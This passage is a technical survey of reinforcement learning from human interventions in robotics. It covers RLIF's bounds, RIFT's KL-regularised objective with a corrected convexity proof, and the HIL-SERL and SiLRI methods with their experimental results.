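The left side is how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The two terms in the minimum are the shortfalls of the reference policy and the expert. The margin δ is the loss in value that the supervisor tolerates at one step. The term ε is the larger of two shares, the share of states visited by π̃ in which its action differs from the expert's and the same share for the reference policy.

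The proof has three steps:

1. An acceptable action avoids an intervention with probability β, and an unacceptable one with probability 1 − β. As long as β is above a half, the way to minimise interventions is to choose acceptable actions everywhere.
2. An acceptable action is at most δ worse than the reference policy's action, if the reference policy acts from then on. The loss is zero where the two actions are the same, so the average loss per step is at most δε.
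3. The learned policy can lose this much at every step. With discounting, the total is δε + γδε + γ²δε + …, which equals δε/(1 − γ).

So π̃ is at most δε/(1 − γ) worse than the reference policy. The same argument applies to the expert, and the tighter of the two bounds gives the minimum.

For DAgger, the bound is V(π*) − V(π_exp) + δε/(1 − γ). It uses the expert's shortfall even when the reference policy's is smaller, because a method that copies actions gets no information from the reference policy. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. Suppose the reference policy falls short of the optimal policy by 5 and the expert by 20, with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The last term is then 10, so RLIF's shortfall is at most 15 and DAgger's is at most 30.

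Luo and colleagues used a one-state problem to show that the bound can't be tightened in general. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. If the reference policy picks the good action with probability x, the supervisor tolerates a policy that picks it with probability x − δ. That policy loses an extra δ at every step, or δ/(1 − γ) in total, which equals the bound's last term when ε = 1.

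The RLIF paper concludes that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under its assumptions. But the theorem compares upper bounds on the loss, and a lower bound of this kind doesn't guarantee a lower loss. The bound is also weak for continuous control. Two policies with real-valued actions almost never choose exactly the same command, so ε is close to 1. If the largest possible loss is 100, a tolerance of 3% could be as large as 3, which makes the last term 300. The bound would then rule nothing out, since it exceeds the largest possible loss.

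The proof also assumes a stricter supervisor than the experiments used. In the proof, the supervisor objects if the policy's action is much worse than the reference policy's action, or much worse than the expert's by the expert's own Q-function. In the experiments, the supervisor compared the policy's action only with the expert's, using Q_ref. Suppose that lifting the peg is worth 0.90, but both the expert and the learner would press on, which is worth 0.74. The supervisor in the proof would object, but the simulated one would not, apart from false alarms. The theorem therefore can't explain why RLIF did well with very poor experts.

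Luo and colleagues also showed that, for problems with finitely many states, learning to avoid interventions needs no more samples, up to constants and logarithms, than learning from the true reward. The number of samples grows with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the expert does. If the best policy takes some action in a state ten times as often as the expert, the coefficient is at least 10. If the expert never takes that action there, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. So even in this analysis, a method that doesn't copy the expert can depend on which states the expert visits and which actions it takes there.

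### Results with good and poor experts

Luo and colleagues first tested the idea on a 6-by-6 grid, where an exact algorithm could compute the values. The learner had to get from one corner to the opposite one along a set route, and never saw the task reward. After 20 rounds of five trajectories each, the learned policy matched the best policy along the route. The learned values still differed from the true ones, so the learner had picked up the right behaviour from the interventions without recovering the task reward.

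The main experiments used three simulated tasks: a robot hand that turns a pen to a target position, a two-legged walker (Walker2d) and a one-legged hopper. Training ran for 100 rounds of five episodes each. Luo and colleagues varied the experts' quality by training them on different amounts of data. The pen scores are success rates. On the other two tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert, and a policy can score higher.

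| Task | Expert's level | RLIF | HG-DAgger | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90% | 88.47 | 73.47 | 54.13 |
| Pen | about 40% | 80.87 | 60.00 | 54.13 |
| Pen | about 10% | 64.04 | 28.53 | 54.13 |
| Walker2d | about 110% | 108.99 | 53.55 | 44.46 |
| Walker2d | about 70% | 99.66 | 44.75 | 44.46 |
| Walker2d | about 20% | 102.85 | 11.94 | 44.46 |
| Hopper | about 110% | 109.17 | 80.30 | 64.77 |
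| Hopper | about 40% | 108.42 | 40.66 | 64.77 |
| Hopper | about 15% | 108.01 | 25.20 | 64.77 |

RLIF's scores on the two walking tasks hardly depended on the expert's skill, while HG-DAgger's were lower with weaker experts. With the weakest expert on each task, HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's corrections, did worse than behaviour cloning, which used no interventions.

The supervisor in these runs was poor at the task but intervened at well-chosen moments. On Walker2d, the 20% expert's takeovers were timed using a Q-function trained on data from a 110% expert. The results therefore show that good timing can replace good corrections. They don't show that a supervisor who is poor at both can train a good policy, and RLIF's scores fell sharply when Luo and colleagues used a worse judge of when to intervene or made the timing random. Since the starting demonstrations were the same, that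 drop is also evidence that the intervention signal contributed to RLIF's performance.

The size of RLIF's lead over HG-DAgger is less certain, because the two methods had different supervisors. HG-DAgger's simulated supervisor intervened when the expert's action differed from the policy's by more than a threshold, even if the expert's action was worse. RLIF's supervisor normally intervened only when the expert's action was better. With a 20% expert, RLIF's rule would have screened out many harmful corrections, at least at the first step of each takeover. HG-DAgger might have done better with RLIF's supervisor, but Luo and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

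RLIF did not win in every case. When the 110% walking expert took over at random and controlled 85% of steps, HG-DAgger scored 112.7, slightly above RLIF's 108.99. Copying works well when the expert is excellent and provides plenty of data. On the pen task with the weakest expert, RLIF led behaviour cloning by about 10 points, less than the reported spread of either method (17.59 for RLIF and 14.24 for cloning). The evidence for learning from well-timed interventions by a poor expert is much stronger on the walking tasks.

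The learning algorithm mattered too. Luo and colleagues also used the same kinds of intervention to test implicit Q-learning, a method designed for fixed datasets. With value-based timing, it averaged 38.45 on Walker2d and 26.89 on Hopper, compared with 103.83 and 108.53 for RLIF with RLPD. Well-timed interventions are therefore not enough, because the learner also has to be able to improve on the actions in its data.

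### Peg insertion and cloth unfolding

For the robot tests, a human operator replaced the simulated supervisor and intervened when the policy appeared to be performing poorly. No Q-function was involved. One task was the peg insertion described earlier. In the other, the same arm had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. A method without a task reward would be useful for this second task because it is hard to write a program that measures how well a cloth is unfolded.

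Luo and colleagues reported that the robot inserted the peg in 20 out of 20 trials after six rounds of interaction, which took about 20 minutes including resets, computation and planned stops. It unfolded the cloth in 19 out of 20 trials after seven rounds. A policy with a true success rate of 86% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 trials.

These tests show that RLIF can learn quickly from a person's timing, even though people don't compute values to within 3%. They are weaker evidence that the intervention signal is enough in general. The operator was an expert user watching for poor performance, the episodes lasted at most five seconds, and the robot started with five trajectories of the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues later found that people tend to step in when progress stalls, rather than in response to single bad actions, as RLIF's supervisor model assumes.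 *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the original RLIF with a version that also had success rewards and safety penalties, in a simulated cabinet-opening task where people chose when to intervene. The original kept pace for about 3,000 steps and then rapidly got worse.

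## The view that avoiding interventions leaves the task open

RLIF gives its top score to any policy that the supervisor never interrupts, even one that keeps a lander away from the ground. Older work on emergency stops avoided this problem by also giving the learner a task reward. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, used stops to end attempts that no longer taught the learner anything useful. This greatly reduced the experience the learner needed, with a small loss in final performance. The stops only had to narrow the search, because the reward determined what to do in the remaining states.

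Without a task reward, something else has to specify what avoiding interventions leaves open about the task. Pronovost and colleagues worked out how much is left open and proposed using the prior policy π0 to specify it. They first titled their paper *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, and the later title refers to its central geometric argument.

### The policies that minimise interventions

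The argument describes a policy by how often it visits each pair of state and action. This visitation distribution is

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Summing over actions gives d(s), the share of discounted time spent in state s, and dividing d(s,a) by d(s) gives back the policy's action probabilities.

Expected interventions and true return are both weighted sums of these entries:

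I(d) = Σ d(s,a) φ(s,a) and R(d) = Σ d(s,a) r(s,a).

For example, suppose a policy spends 3% of its discounted time on actions the supervisor always stops and 10% on actions the supervisor stops half the time. Then I is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. Both sums are per-step averages, and dividing them by 1 − γ gives the usual discounted totals.

Some visitation distributions are impossible. A robot can't spend a fifth of its time with the peg in the hole unless it also spends time getting the peg there. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give the condition as

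d(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′),

where μ is the distribution of starting states and P(s|s′,a′) is the chance that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. There is one such equation for each state, and all of them are linear. With finitely many states and actions, the distributions that satisfy them form a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a cube. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, along an edge or across a whole side, and each of these is called a face. The policies that minimise interventions therefore form a face of the polytope.

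Suppose the lander chooses once between landing, hovering and crashing. Its visitation distribution is three probabilities, and the possible distributions form a triangle with one action at each corner. If the supervisor stops only crashes, the minimising face is the edge between landing and hovering. If the supervisor stops hovering too, the face shrinks to the landing corner. If the supervisor stops all three actions equally often, the face is the whole triangle.

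When at least one policy avoids interventions completely, the face amounts to a list of allowed actions in each state. An action is allowed if some intervention-free policy ever takes it in that state. The list can exclude actions that the supervisor never stops. For example, the supervisor may not stop a steep dive, but the dive may leave the lander moving too fast to avoid being stopped later.

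False alarms needn't change which policies receive the fewest interventions. RLIF's simulated supervisor errs about 5% of the time, so its intervention probability is 0.05 plus 0.9 times that of a supervisor who makes no errors. Adding a constant and rescaling don't affect which policies have the minimum, so the errors mainly make the signal a tenth weaker.

### A formal measure of informativeness

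Informativeness depends on how much the true return can vary across the face. Pronovost and colleagues use the largest difference between any two of its points,

ε = max |R(d₁) − R(d₂)|,

where d₁ and d₂ both minimise interventions. A small ε means an informative supervisor. If landing is worth 1, hovering 0 and crashing −1, a supervisor who stops only crashes has ε = 1. One who also stops hovering has ε = 0, and one who intervenes at random has ε = 2.

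Their Proposition 4 follows directly from this definition. Any method that picks a policy from the face does at most ε worse than the best policy there. When ε is close to 0, it hardly matters how the method chooses, and signal-only learning is enough.

However, the best policy on the face may be a poor one. If a supervisor stops both landing and crashing, the learner can only hover. The supervisor then counts as perfectly informative, with ε equal to 0, but the learner never lands. The measure captures how completely interventions determine behaviour, and it is a good guide to performance only if the supervisor does not stop good behaviour.

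If a supervisor stops every action whose long-term value is more than B below the best action's, then ε is at most B per step, or B/(1 − γ) in total. This follows from the same reasoning as Luo and colleagues' bound. With γ = 0.99 and B = 0.01, the total can reach 1, the entire reward for inserting a peg.

This can happen even when the supervisor seems strict. Suppose the best policy would insert a peg in ten steps, which gives a value of 0.90, but the learner holds still. If the best policy takes over at the next step, success comes one step later and the value is 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.89. The loss is only 1%, so a supervisor with RLIF's tolerance of 3% has no reason to intervene. The same is true at every later step. Apart from false alarms, the learner can hold still forever without a penalty, although its return is 0.

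### How a regulariser chooses a policy

If many policies minimise interventions, the training objective needs a second term to choose between them. Pronovost and colleagues minimise

I(d) + ωΨ(d),

where Ψ is a regulariser, a function that assigns a cost to each visitation distribution, and ω > 0 sets its weight. They require Ψ to be strictly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl and has a single lowest point on any face.

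Their Lemma 1 states that each ω has exactly one best visitation distribution and that, as ω approaches 0, this distribution approaches the point on the minimising face where Ψ is lowest. When ω is tiny, even a small excess of interventions outweighs any reduction in Ψ, so the solution has to approach the face. All points on the face have equally few interventions, so Ψ alone determines which one the solution approaches. A regulariser can therefore have a large effect on behaviour even when its weight is close to zero.

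Their main choice for Ψ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior policy, averaged over the states that the learner visits:

Ψ(d) = Σ d(s,a) log[π(a|s)/π0(a|s)].

This is 0 if the learner acts exactly like the prior. It grows as the learner shifts towards actions that are unlikely under the prior.

Theorem 1 gives another way to read this penalty. The logarithm splits into log π(a|s) and −log π0(a|s). The average of the first part is minus the policy's entropy, and the second part acts like a negative reward. Minimising Ψ on the face is therefore the same as maximising

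Σ d(s,a) log π0(a|s) + Σ d(s) H(π(·|s)),

using only the allowed actions. In other words, a weak pull towards π0 acts like a task reward of log π0 on whatever the interventions leave allowed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, take the same reward view of KL penalties in their work on adapting existing policies. Signal-only learning with soft actor-critic has the entropy bonus but no log π0 term. On the allowed actions, it therefore behaves as if the task reward were zero, and it keeps its behaviour as varied as possible.

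The log π0 reward also affects choices made well before an intervention. Suppose the prior approaches a hole from the left or the right equally often. After a left approach, it puts 90% of its probability on actions the supervisor would stop, compared with 10% after a right approach. Either approach can be followed by an allowed action, but the penalty for departing from the prior is much larger after a left approach. With little discounting, the regularised policy therefore approaches from the right about 90% of the time.

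Whether a signal-only learner forgets its starting policy depends partly on the training algorithm. Müller and Cayci analysed natural policy gradient, an update rule that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities. They proved that an idealised, continuous-time version passes through exactly the solutions of the KL-regularised problem. With intervention penalties, running it for time t therefore gives the same policy as a pull towards the starting policy with ω = 1/t. As t goes to infinity, the policy approaches the one on the minimising face that is closest to the start in KL divergence. Training this way therefore favours policies close to π0 without any explicit pull. Soft actor-critic doesn't have this property in theory, because its entropy bonus determines a single best policy wherever training starts.

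Müller and Cayci's results also show that the pull need not add many interventions. Interventions exceed the minimum by at most ω times the KL divergence between the nearest policy on the face and the prior. For small ω, this excess shrinks exponentially as 1/ω grows. In practice, ω can't be arbitrarily small, because the pull has no reliable effect if the differences in ω log π0 are smaller than the errors in the critic's estimates.

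### Landing, hovering and crashing

The single-choice lander shows both how a prior can help and how it can hurt. Only crashing leads to a stop, so φ is 1 for crashing and 0 for the other two actions. The regularised policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

π0(a) exp(−φ(a)/ω).

When ω is very small, the probability of crashing is nearly 0, and landing and hovering keep their relative weights under the prior. Suppose the prior assigns probability 0.5 to landing, 0.2 to hovering and 0.3 to crashing. The new probability of landing is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.714. An entropy bonus alone splits the probability evenly between landing and hovering, so the learner lands half the time.

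Now suppose the prior's probabilities are 0.1 for landing, 0.6 for hovering and 0.3 for crashing. The pull towards this prior gives a landing probability of 0.1/0.7, or 0.143. The return rises from the prior's −0.2 to 0.143, but the entropy bonus would have given 0.5. In this example, the pull gives a higher return than entropy alone exactly when the prior lands more often than it hovers. How often the prior crashes makes no difference once ω is small.

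Larger weights leave some crashes. Each cell below gives the crash rate, followed by the return.

| Weight ω | Pull towards 0.5/0.2/0.3 | Pull towards 0.1/0.6/0.3 | Entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.9%; 0.24 | 27.9%; −0.18 | 31.1%; 0.03 |
| 1 | 13.6%; 0.48 | 13.6%; −0.01 | 15.5%; 0.27 |
| Close to 0 | 0%; 0.71 | 0%; 0.14 | 0%; 0.50 |

At ω = 10, the learner with only an entropy bonus crashes 31.1% of the time, slightly more than the first prior's 30%. Strong entropy regularisation pulls the policy towards choosing all three actions equally often, which would make it crash a third of the time. Training on interventions can thus produce more interventions than keeping the prior unchanged.

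The difference is greater if the machine always takes its most likely action, as the policies in Pronovost and colleagues' simulations did at test time. With a small ω, the machine then lands every time under the first prior and hovers every time under the second.

No other method of choosing from the face would solve this in general. By Proposition 3, if the face contains at least two visitation distributions, then for any method that selects one of them there is a task on which another is better. The proof uses a second distribution that differs from the selected one at some state and action. If the second visits that pair more often, a reward of 1 there makes it better, and if it visits less often, a reward of −1 does. The result applies to both a pull towards the prior and an entropy bonus. It doesn't make all methods equally good in practice, since people usually train a prior on the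 task they want done.

How much a prior helps therefore depends on how well log π0 matches the true reward on the allowed actions. Pronovost and colleagues show that if the two differ by at most κ, the return is within 2κ + log|A| of the best on the face, where |A| is the number of actions.

This bound is loose. For the first prior, adding 1.65 to log π0 gives 0.96 for landing and 0.04 for hovering, close to the true rewards of 1 and 0. Adding the same constant to both actions' values doesn't change which policy is best. But log 3 is 1.10, so the bound still allows a loss of 1.18, which is more than the largest possible loss on the face. The actual loss is 0.29. With real-valued actions, the set of actions is infinite, so the bound gives no limit.

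### Fewer interventions but a lower return

Pulling the policy towards the prior carries a guarantee that an entropy bonus lacks. Pronovost and colleagues proved in Lemma 2 that, if the prior isn't already on the minimising face, the regularised policy has strictly fewer expected interventions than the prior at every ω > 0. The prior has the lowest possible Ψ, so a policy can have a lower total cost only if it has fewer expected interventions.

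The proof also has to show that some policy has a lower total cost. It mixes the prior's visitation distribution with a small share η of a better one, which reduces interventions in proportion to η. It then uses the continuity of Ψ to conclude that the added penalty tends to 0. That isn't quite enough, because a penalty that also shrank in proportion to η could cancel the reduction. The KL penalty has zero slope at the prior, so for small η it grows with η² and is smaller than the reduction. The lemma therefore holds for the KL penalty, but continuity alone doesn't prove it for every regulariser.

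Reducing interventions improves performance at the task only if the supervisor stops the right actions. Suppose the third action is a fast landing worth 0.9 instead of a crash, and a cautious supervisor stops it every time. The prior lands gently with probability 0.1, hovers with probability 0.3 and lands fast with probability 0.6, so its return is 0.1 + 0.54 = 0.64. After training with a small ω, the policy never lands fast. It lands gently 25% of the time and hovers 75% of the time. Interventions fall from 60% to none, as the lemma guarantees, but the return falls from 0.64 to 0.25.

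Pronovost and colleagues also looked for conditions under which interventions move a policy towards an expert's. If the learner received α log π_E(a|s) − α log π0(a|s) on top of the prior's implicit reward, where π_E is the expert's policy, it would learn exactly π_E. The intervention signal is much coarser, but it pushes the policy in the same direction if the supervisor tends to stop actions that the prior takes more often than the expert does.

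The other condition uses visitation. They measured the distance from the expert's policy by the KL divergence KL(π_E ‖ π), averaged over the states that the expert visits. A small penalty on interventions reduces this distance, to a first approximation, if

Σ φ(s,a)[d(s,a) − d_E(s,a)] > 0,

where d belongs to the current policy and d_E to the expert. The condition holds if the learner visits the places where the supervisor intervenes more than the expert would. When φ depends only on the state, the same test works with state visits alone. A supervisor can therefore help by signalling that the robot is somewhere it shouldn't be, without being able to judge its exact commands.

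Even this condition doesn't guarantee a higher return, because a policy can match the expert more often but earn less if it makes worse mistakes the rest of the time. In the fast-landing example, if the expert always lands gently, the condition holds: the learner lands fast 60% of the time and the expert never does, so the sum is 0.6. Training brings the policy closer to the expert's by raising the probability of a gentle landing from 0.1 to 0.25. But the rest of the probability taken from fast landings, which are worth 0.9, goes to an action worth nothing.

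### A sign error in the convexity proof

Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 both need the KL penalty to be strictly convex in the visitation distribution. The appendix to Pronovost and colleagues' paper writes the penalty as

Σ d(s,a) log d(s,a) − Σ d(s) log d(s) − Σ d(s,a) log π0(a|s).

It correctly calls the first term strictly convex and the third linear. It also calls the second term convex because x log x is convex, but the minus sign makes −Σ d(s) log d(s) concave. The sum of a convex and a concave function can be convex, concave, or neither, so the argument as written doesn't prove the claim.

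The claim is still true, and the log-sum inequality repairs most of the proof. This inequality implies that x log(x/y) is convex in x and y together. With x = d(s,a) and y = d(s), the first two terms combine into

F(d) = Σ d(s,a) log[d(s,a)/d(s)],

which is a sum of convex functions. The third term is linear, so the whole penalty is convex. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) contains another proof and notes that the convexity of this function isn't immediately obvious.

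The inequality alone doesn't make the function strictly convex. Doubling every entry of d doubles F(d), so the function is linear in that direction. Müller and Cayci point out that strict convexity holds only within the polytope, where doubling isn't possible because the entries must add up to 1 and satisfy the equations for each state.

One more step completes the repair. Take two visitation distributions, d₁ and d₀, with policies π₁ and π₀. Let π_m be the policy that belongs to the mixture λd₁ + (1 − λ)d₀, where λ is between 0 and 1. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the mixture's value of F falls below the weighted average of F(d₁) and F(d₀) by

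λ Σ d₁(s,a) log[π₁(a|s)/π_m(a|s)] + (1 − λ) Σ d₀(s,a) log[π₀(a|s)/π_m(a|s)].

Each sum is an average KL divergence, so neither can be negative. Both are 0 only if π₁ and π₀ match π_m in every state that they visit. In that case all three policies visit the same states equally often, and d₁ and d₀ are the same distribution. So the difference is positive whenever d₁ and d₀ are not the same, which is what strict convexity means.

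*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves more generally that any strictly convex penalty on a policy's action probabilities stays strictly convex in the visitation distribution. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise describes entropy as a strictly concave function of that distribution. The sign error therefore doesn't affect the conclusions for problems with finitely many states and actions. For continuous control, the polytope is an idealisation in any case, and neural networks only approximate the solution.

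### Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning

Pronovost and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). It looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ(−φ(sₜ,aₜ) − ω KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π0(·|sₜ)))].

The first term penalises interventions and the second penalises departures from the prior. With ω = 0, only the intervention penalty remains.

RIFT solves this with residual Q-learning, a method for adapting an existing policy to new requirements. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and assumes that the existing policy, the prior, was trained to imitate demonstrations of a task whose reward r₀ is unknown. The aim is to maximise a weighted sum of r₀ and a known additional reward. In RIFT, the additional reward is −1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise.

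The method works without r₀ because the prior's action probabilities contain enough information about it. Li and colleagues modelled the prior as

π0(a|s) = exp(Q₀(s,a)/τ)/Z(s),

where Q₀ is the value function for the old task, τ sets how random the prior is and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q₀ = τ log π0 + τ log Z. The critic then learns only the residual, Q_R = Q − wQ₀, where Q is the value for the combined task and w is the weight on r₀. When log π0 replaces Q₀ in the usual update, the unknown log Z terms appear twice with opposite signs and cancel. The product wτ remains, and Li and colleagues treated it as a single number to tune. In RIFT that number is ω.

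For continuous actions, the residual version of soft actor-critic trains the critic towards the target

−e + γ[Q_R(s′,a′) + ω log π0(a′|s′) − α log π(a′|s′)],

where e is 1 if the supervisor intervened and 0 if not, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action drawn from the current policy. RIFT uses the full target even when a stop ends the episode. The actor learns to choose actions with a high Q_R(s,a) + ω log π0(a|s), with an entropy bonus of weight α. A command that led to no interventions can therefore still score badly if the prior would almost never choose it.

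Like RLIF, RIFT alternates between supervised runs and training on the stored steps, but its actor starts as the prior policy and its updates use residual Q-learning. If the supervisor takes control after a stop, the supervisor's steps can go into the buffer as further examples without interventions. The loop can continue until interventions are rare enough.

*MEReQ* (2024) had already combined residual Q-learning with human interventions, but it infers the additional reward from those interventions. RIFT fixes that reward in advance, so it doesn't have to estimate a person's preferences from a few interventions. It relies more on the prior for everything the interventions leave open.

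The objective is an exact KL penalty only if the entropy weight α equals ω, but in the lunar lander and two-legged walker experiments, the training software adjusted α automatically. Changing α relative to ω changes how strongly the policy favours the prior's preferred actions. In the first lander example, the landing probability is 0.714 when the weights are equal. It would be 0.61 if α were twice ω and 0.86 if α were half of ω.

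The new critic also needs a warm-up period, because its estimates start out arbitrary and an actor that followed them immediately could lose what the prior had learned. Pronovost and colleagues kept the actor fixed for the first 200,000 of 2.5 million training steps for the lander, and for 400,000 steps for the walker and a running robot called Half Cheetah. They chose the length by setting the additional reward to zero and checking that performance stayed stable, since a learner with no new reward should keep the prior policy. On a robot that takes ten commands a second, 200,000 steps would last about five and a half hours.

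When Pronovost and colleagues used the exact log π0 on Half Cheetah, performance collapsed even with zero additional reward and a long warm-up. They suspected that the learner was moving towards extreme commands. The usual soft actor-critic policy draws each command from a bell curve and squashes it into the range from −1 to 1, which can concentrate probability near the ends of the range. The command with the highest probability density may therefore be far from those the prior normally uses. A log π0 term with too little entropy bonus would reward a move towards the extremes, whereas an exact KL penalty wouldn't.

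Their solution was to replace the prior with an ordinary bell curve centred on its usual command m(s), with a standard deviation of 0.05. Apart from a constant, the prior term becomes

ω log π0(a|s) ≈ −(ω/(2 × 0.05²)) ‖a − m(s)‖².

With ω = 0.001, the penalty is 0.2 times the squared distance from the prior's command. Moving one motor command by 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.05 per step, compared with 1 for an intervention.

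This stand-in makes training more stable but discards some of the information in the prior. The exact log π0 can reflect that the prior lands half the time and hovers a fifth of the time, whereas the stand-in keeps only one command per state and treats the prior as equally certain everywhere. The choice between allowed actions then depends on which is closest to that command. Suppose the prior sets the lander's thrust to 0.1 and falls too fast, while a thrust of 0.3 would land it gently and 0.6 would make it hover. Landing gently needs a smaller change in thrust than hovering, so its penalty is lower (0.008 compared with 0.05), even if the prior always crashes.

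## The view that interventions should guide exploration for a task reward

RLIF and RIFT don't use a task reward. If someone can supply one, it defines the goal, so a lander that hovers forever earns nothing even if nobody intervenes. Interventions then only need to help the learner find the reward.

The learner usually needs that help, because the typical reward in robotics is sparse: 1 when the task is done and 0 at every other step. Until the first success, every reward in the buffer is 0, so the critic can't learn which actions are better. If a person takes over, moves the peg above the hole and hands back control, the policy is only a few steps from a reward. Once the policy succeeds from there, training passes the value back to earlier steps. The policy doesn't have to copy the person, and if it finds a quicker way to insert the peg, discounting gives the quicker way a higher value.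 In principle, poor corrections can slow this kind of learning but can't limit how good the final policy becomes.

### HIL-SERL

The standard system of this kind is HIL-SERL, short for Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, described it a year before the paper appeared in the journal *Science Robotics*. Two of them, Jianlan Luo and Sergey Levine, had also worked on RLIF. Training has four parts:

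1. Collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else by driving the robot by hand, which takes around five minutes. Train a classifier to tell them apart from camera images, and use its verdict as the reward.
2. Record 20 to 30 demonstrations and put them in a demonstration buffer.
3. Run the policy while an operator watches and takes over at times. Store the human-controlled steps in both the demonstration buffer and the online buffer, and the policy's own steps only in the online buffer.
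4. Update the policy with RLPD, drawing half of every batch from each buffer.

HIL-SERL stores corrections in both the demonstration buffer and the online buffer, which gives them more weight in training. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the online buffer 20,000, a correction is sampled 11 times as often as one of the policy's own steps. Otherwise HIL-SERL treats all steps alike, with no penalty for interventions and no term for imitating corrections.

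In 2024 HIL-SERL learned twelve tasks, including pushing a memory card into a motherboard, fitting the panels of an IKEA shelf and flipping an object in a pan. It succeeded in all 100 test trials on each. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for threading a timing belt over pulleys with two arms, which took six hours. Luo, Xu and colleagues also ran the imitation method HG-DAgger on ten of the tasks, with as many episodes and a similar number of interventions. Its success rate averaged 54%, and was 2% on the timing belt. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for HG-DAgger's.

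The best evidence that the corrections mattered comes from three tasks on which the team replaced them with 200 demonstrations. Success fell to 48% on the memory card and to 0% on a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% on the pan. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it was 0% on all three. So corrections were essential for the dashboard, very useful for the memory card and unnecessary for the pan task, which is a quick throwing motion that a person can hardly correct halfway through.

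Luo, Xu and colleagues advised operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warned against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this leads the critic to overestimate values, especially early in training. If the person always finishes the task, every success in the buffer follows human control, and the critic starts to value early states as though the policy could finish from them. Their own practice partly conflicts with this advice, since they reported using long takeovers while the policy was immature and shortening them as it improved.

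Later work has extended this approach to robots that drive and grasp at the same time. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) uses a yes-or-no success reward, and people control less than 20% of the steps.

### What equal treatment gets wrong

Researchers have made two complaints about treating every step alike. The first is that it wastes corrections. A correction immediately shows what to do, but HIL-SERL's policy doesn't learn from it until the critic has learned that the correction was good, and early in training the critic's estimates are almost uninformative.

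The other problem with this view is that it overvalues the steps before a takeover. In the peg episode, the policy is still pressing down on the jammed peg at step 29, yet the attempt succeeds at step 48. With γ = 0.99, a success 19 steps away is worth 0.83. If the critic gives step 29 that value, it has learned that pressing on a jammed peg is good, even though that is why the person intervened.

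An exact critic would mostly avoid this error, because the value of step 29 depends on what the policy itself would do next with the jammed peg, and the person's rescue doesn't change that. But a neural network that has just learned that lifting the peg is worth 0.83 tends to raise its estimates for other actions in the same position too, and training then passes the excess back to step 29. The error should be worst when the critic has been trained on few examples of failure.

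### SiLRI follows people where they are consistent

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, examined 20 demonstrations in which people hung a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied a lot in the states that needed precision. The team's method, SiLRI, stays close to the human's actions in states where people act consistently and relies on the critic where they don't.

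To do this, it fits a model of the person to the demonstrations and corrections. For each state s, the model gives an average command β(s) and a spread σ(s). The policy then minimises

[−Q(s,π(s)) + λ(s)‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s)),

where π(s) is the policy's command and λ(s) is a weight that differs from state to state. When λ is 0, only the critic matters. When λ is very large, the policy simply copies the model of the person. At λ = 1 the two terms have equal weight.

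A separate network sets λ. Training raises λ in states where the squared distance ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² is greater than 6σ(s) + 0.1, and lowers it elsewhere. Commands have six numbers, each between −1 and 1. If the spread σ(s) is 0.05, the limit is 0.4, so each number can differ from the person's by about 0.26 before λ starts to grow. If the spread is 0.2, each can differ by about 0.47. The rule used in training is a heuristic, because the derivation in the paper's appendix compares the squared distance with σ² instead of σ, which would give a much tighter limit for small spreads.

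As the robot learned to open a cabinet, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and later settled at about 0.3, which gives the critic 77% of the weight. So training shifted from mostly imitation to mostly reinforcement learning without a preset schedule.

Zhao and colleagues trained on eight tasks with two types of robot arm, for 40 to 65 minutes each. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL took. The table gives final success rates on four of the tasks, from 15 trials each. The second figure in each cell is for trials in which someone moved the object during the attempt. ConRFT also combines reinforcement learning with imitation, but fixes the imitation term's weight at 0.5.

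| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93%; 7% | 93%; 33% | 100%; 47% | 100%; 93% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 53%; 27% | 27%; 20% | 47%; 27% | 67%; 47% |
| Hang a knot | 53%; 27% | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% | 100%; 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87%; 27% | 47%; 27% | 87%; 60% | 87%; 80% |

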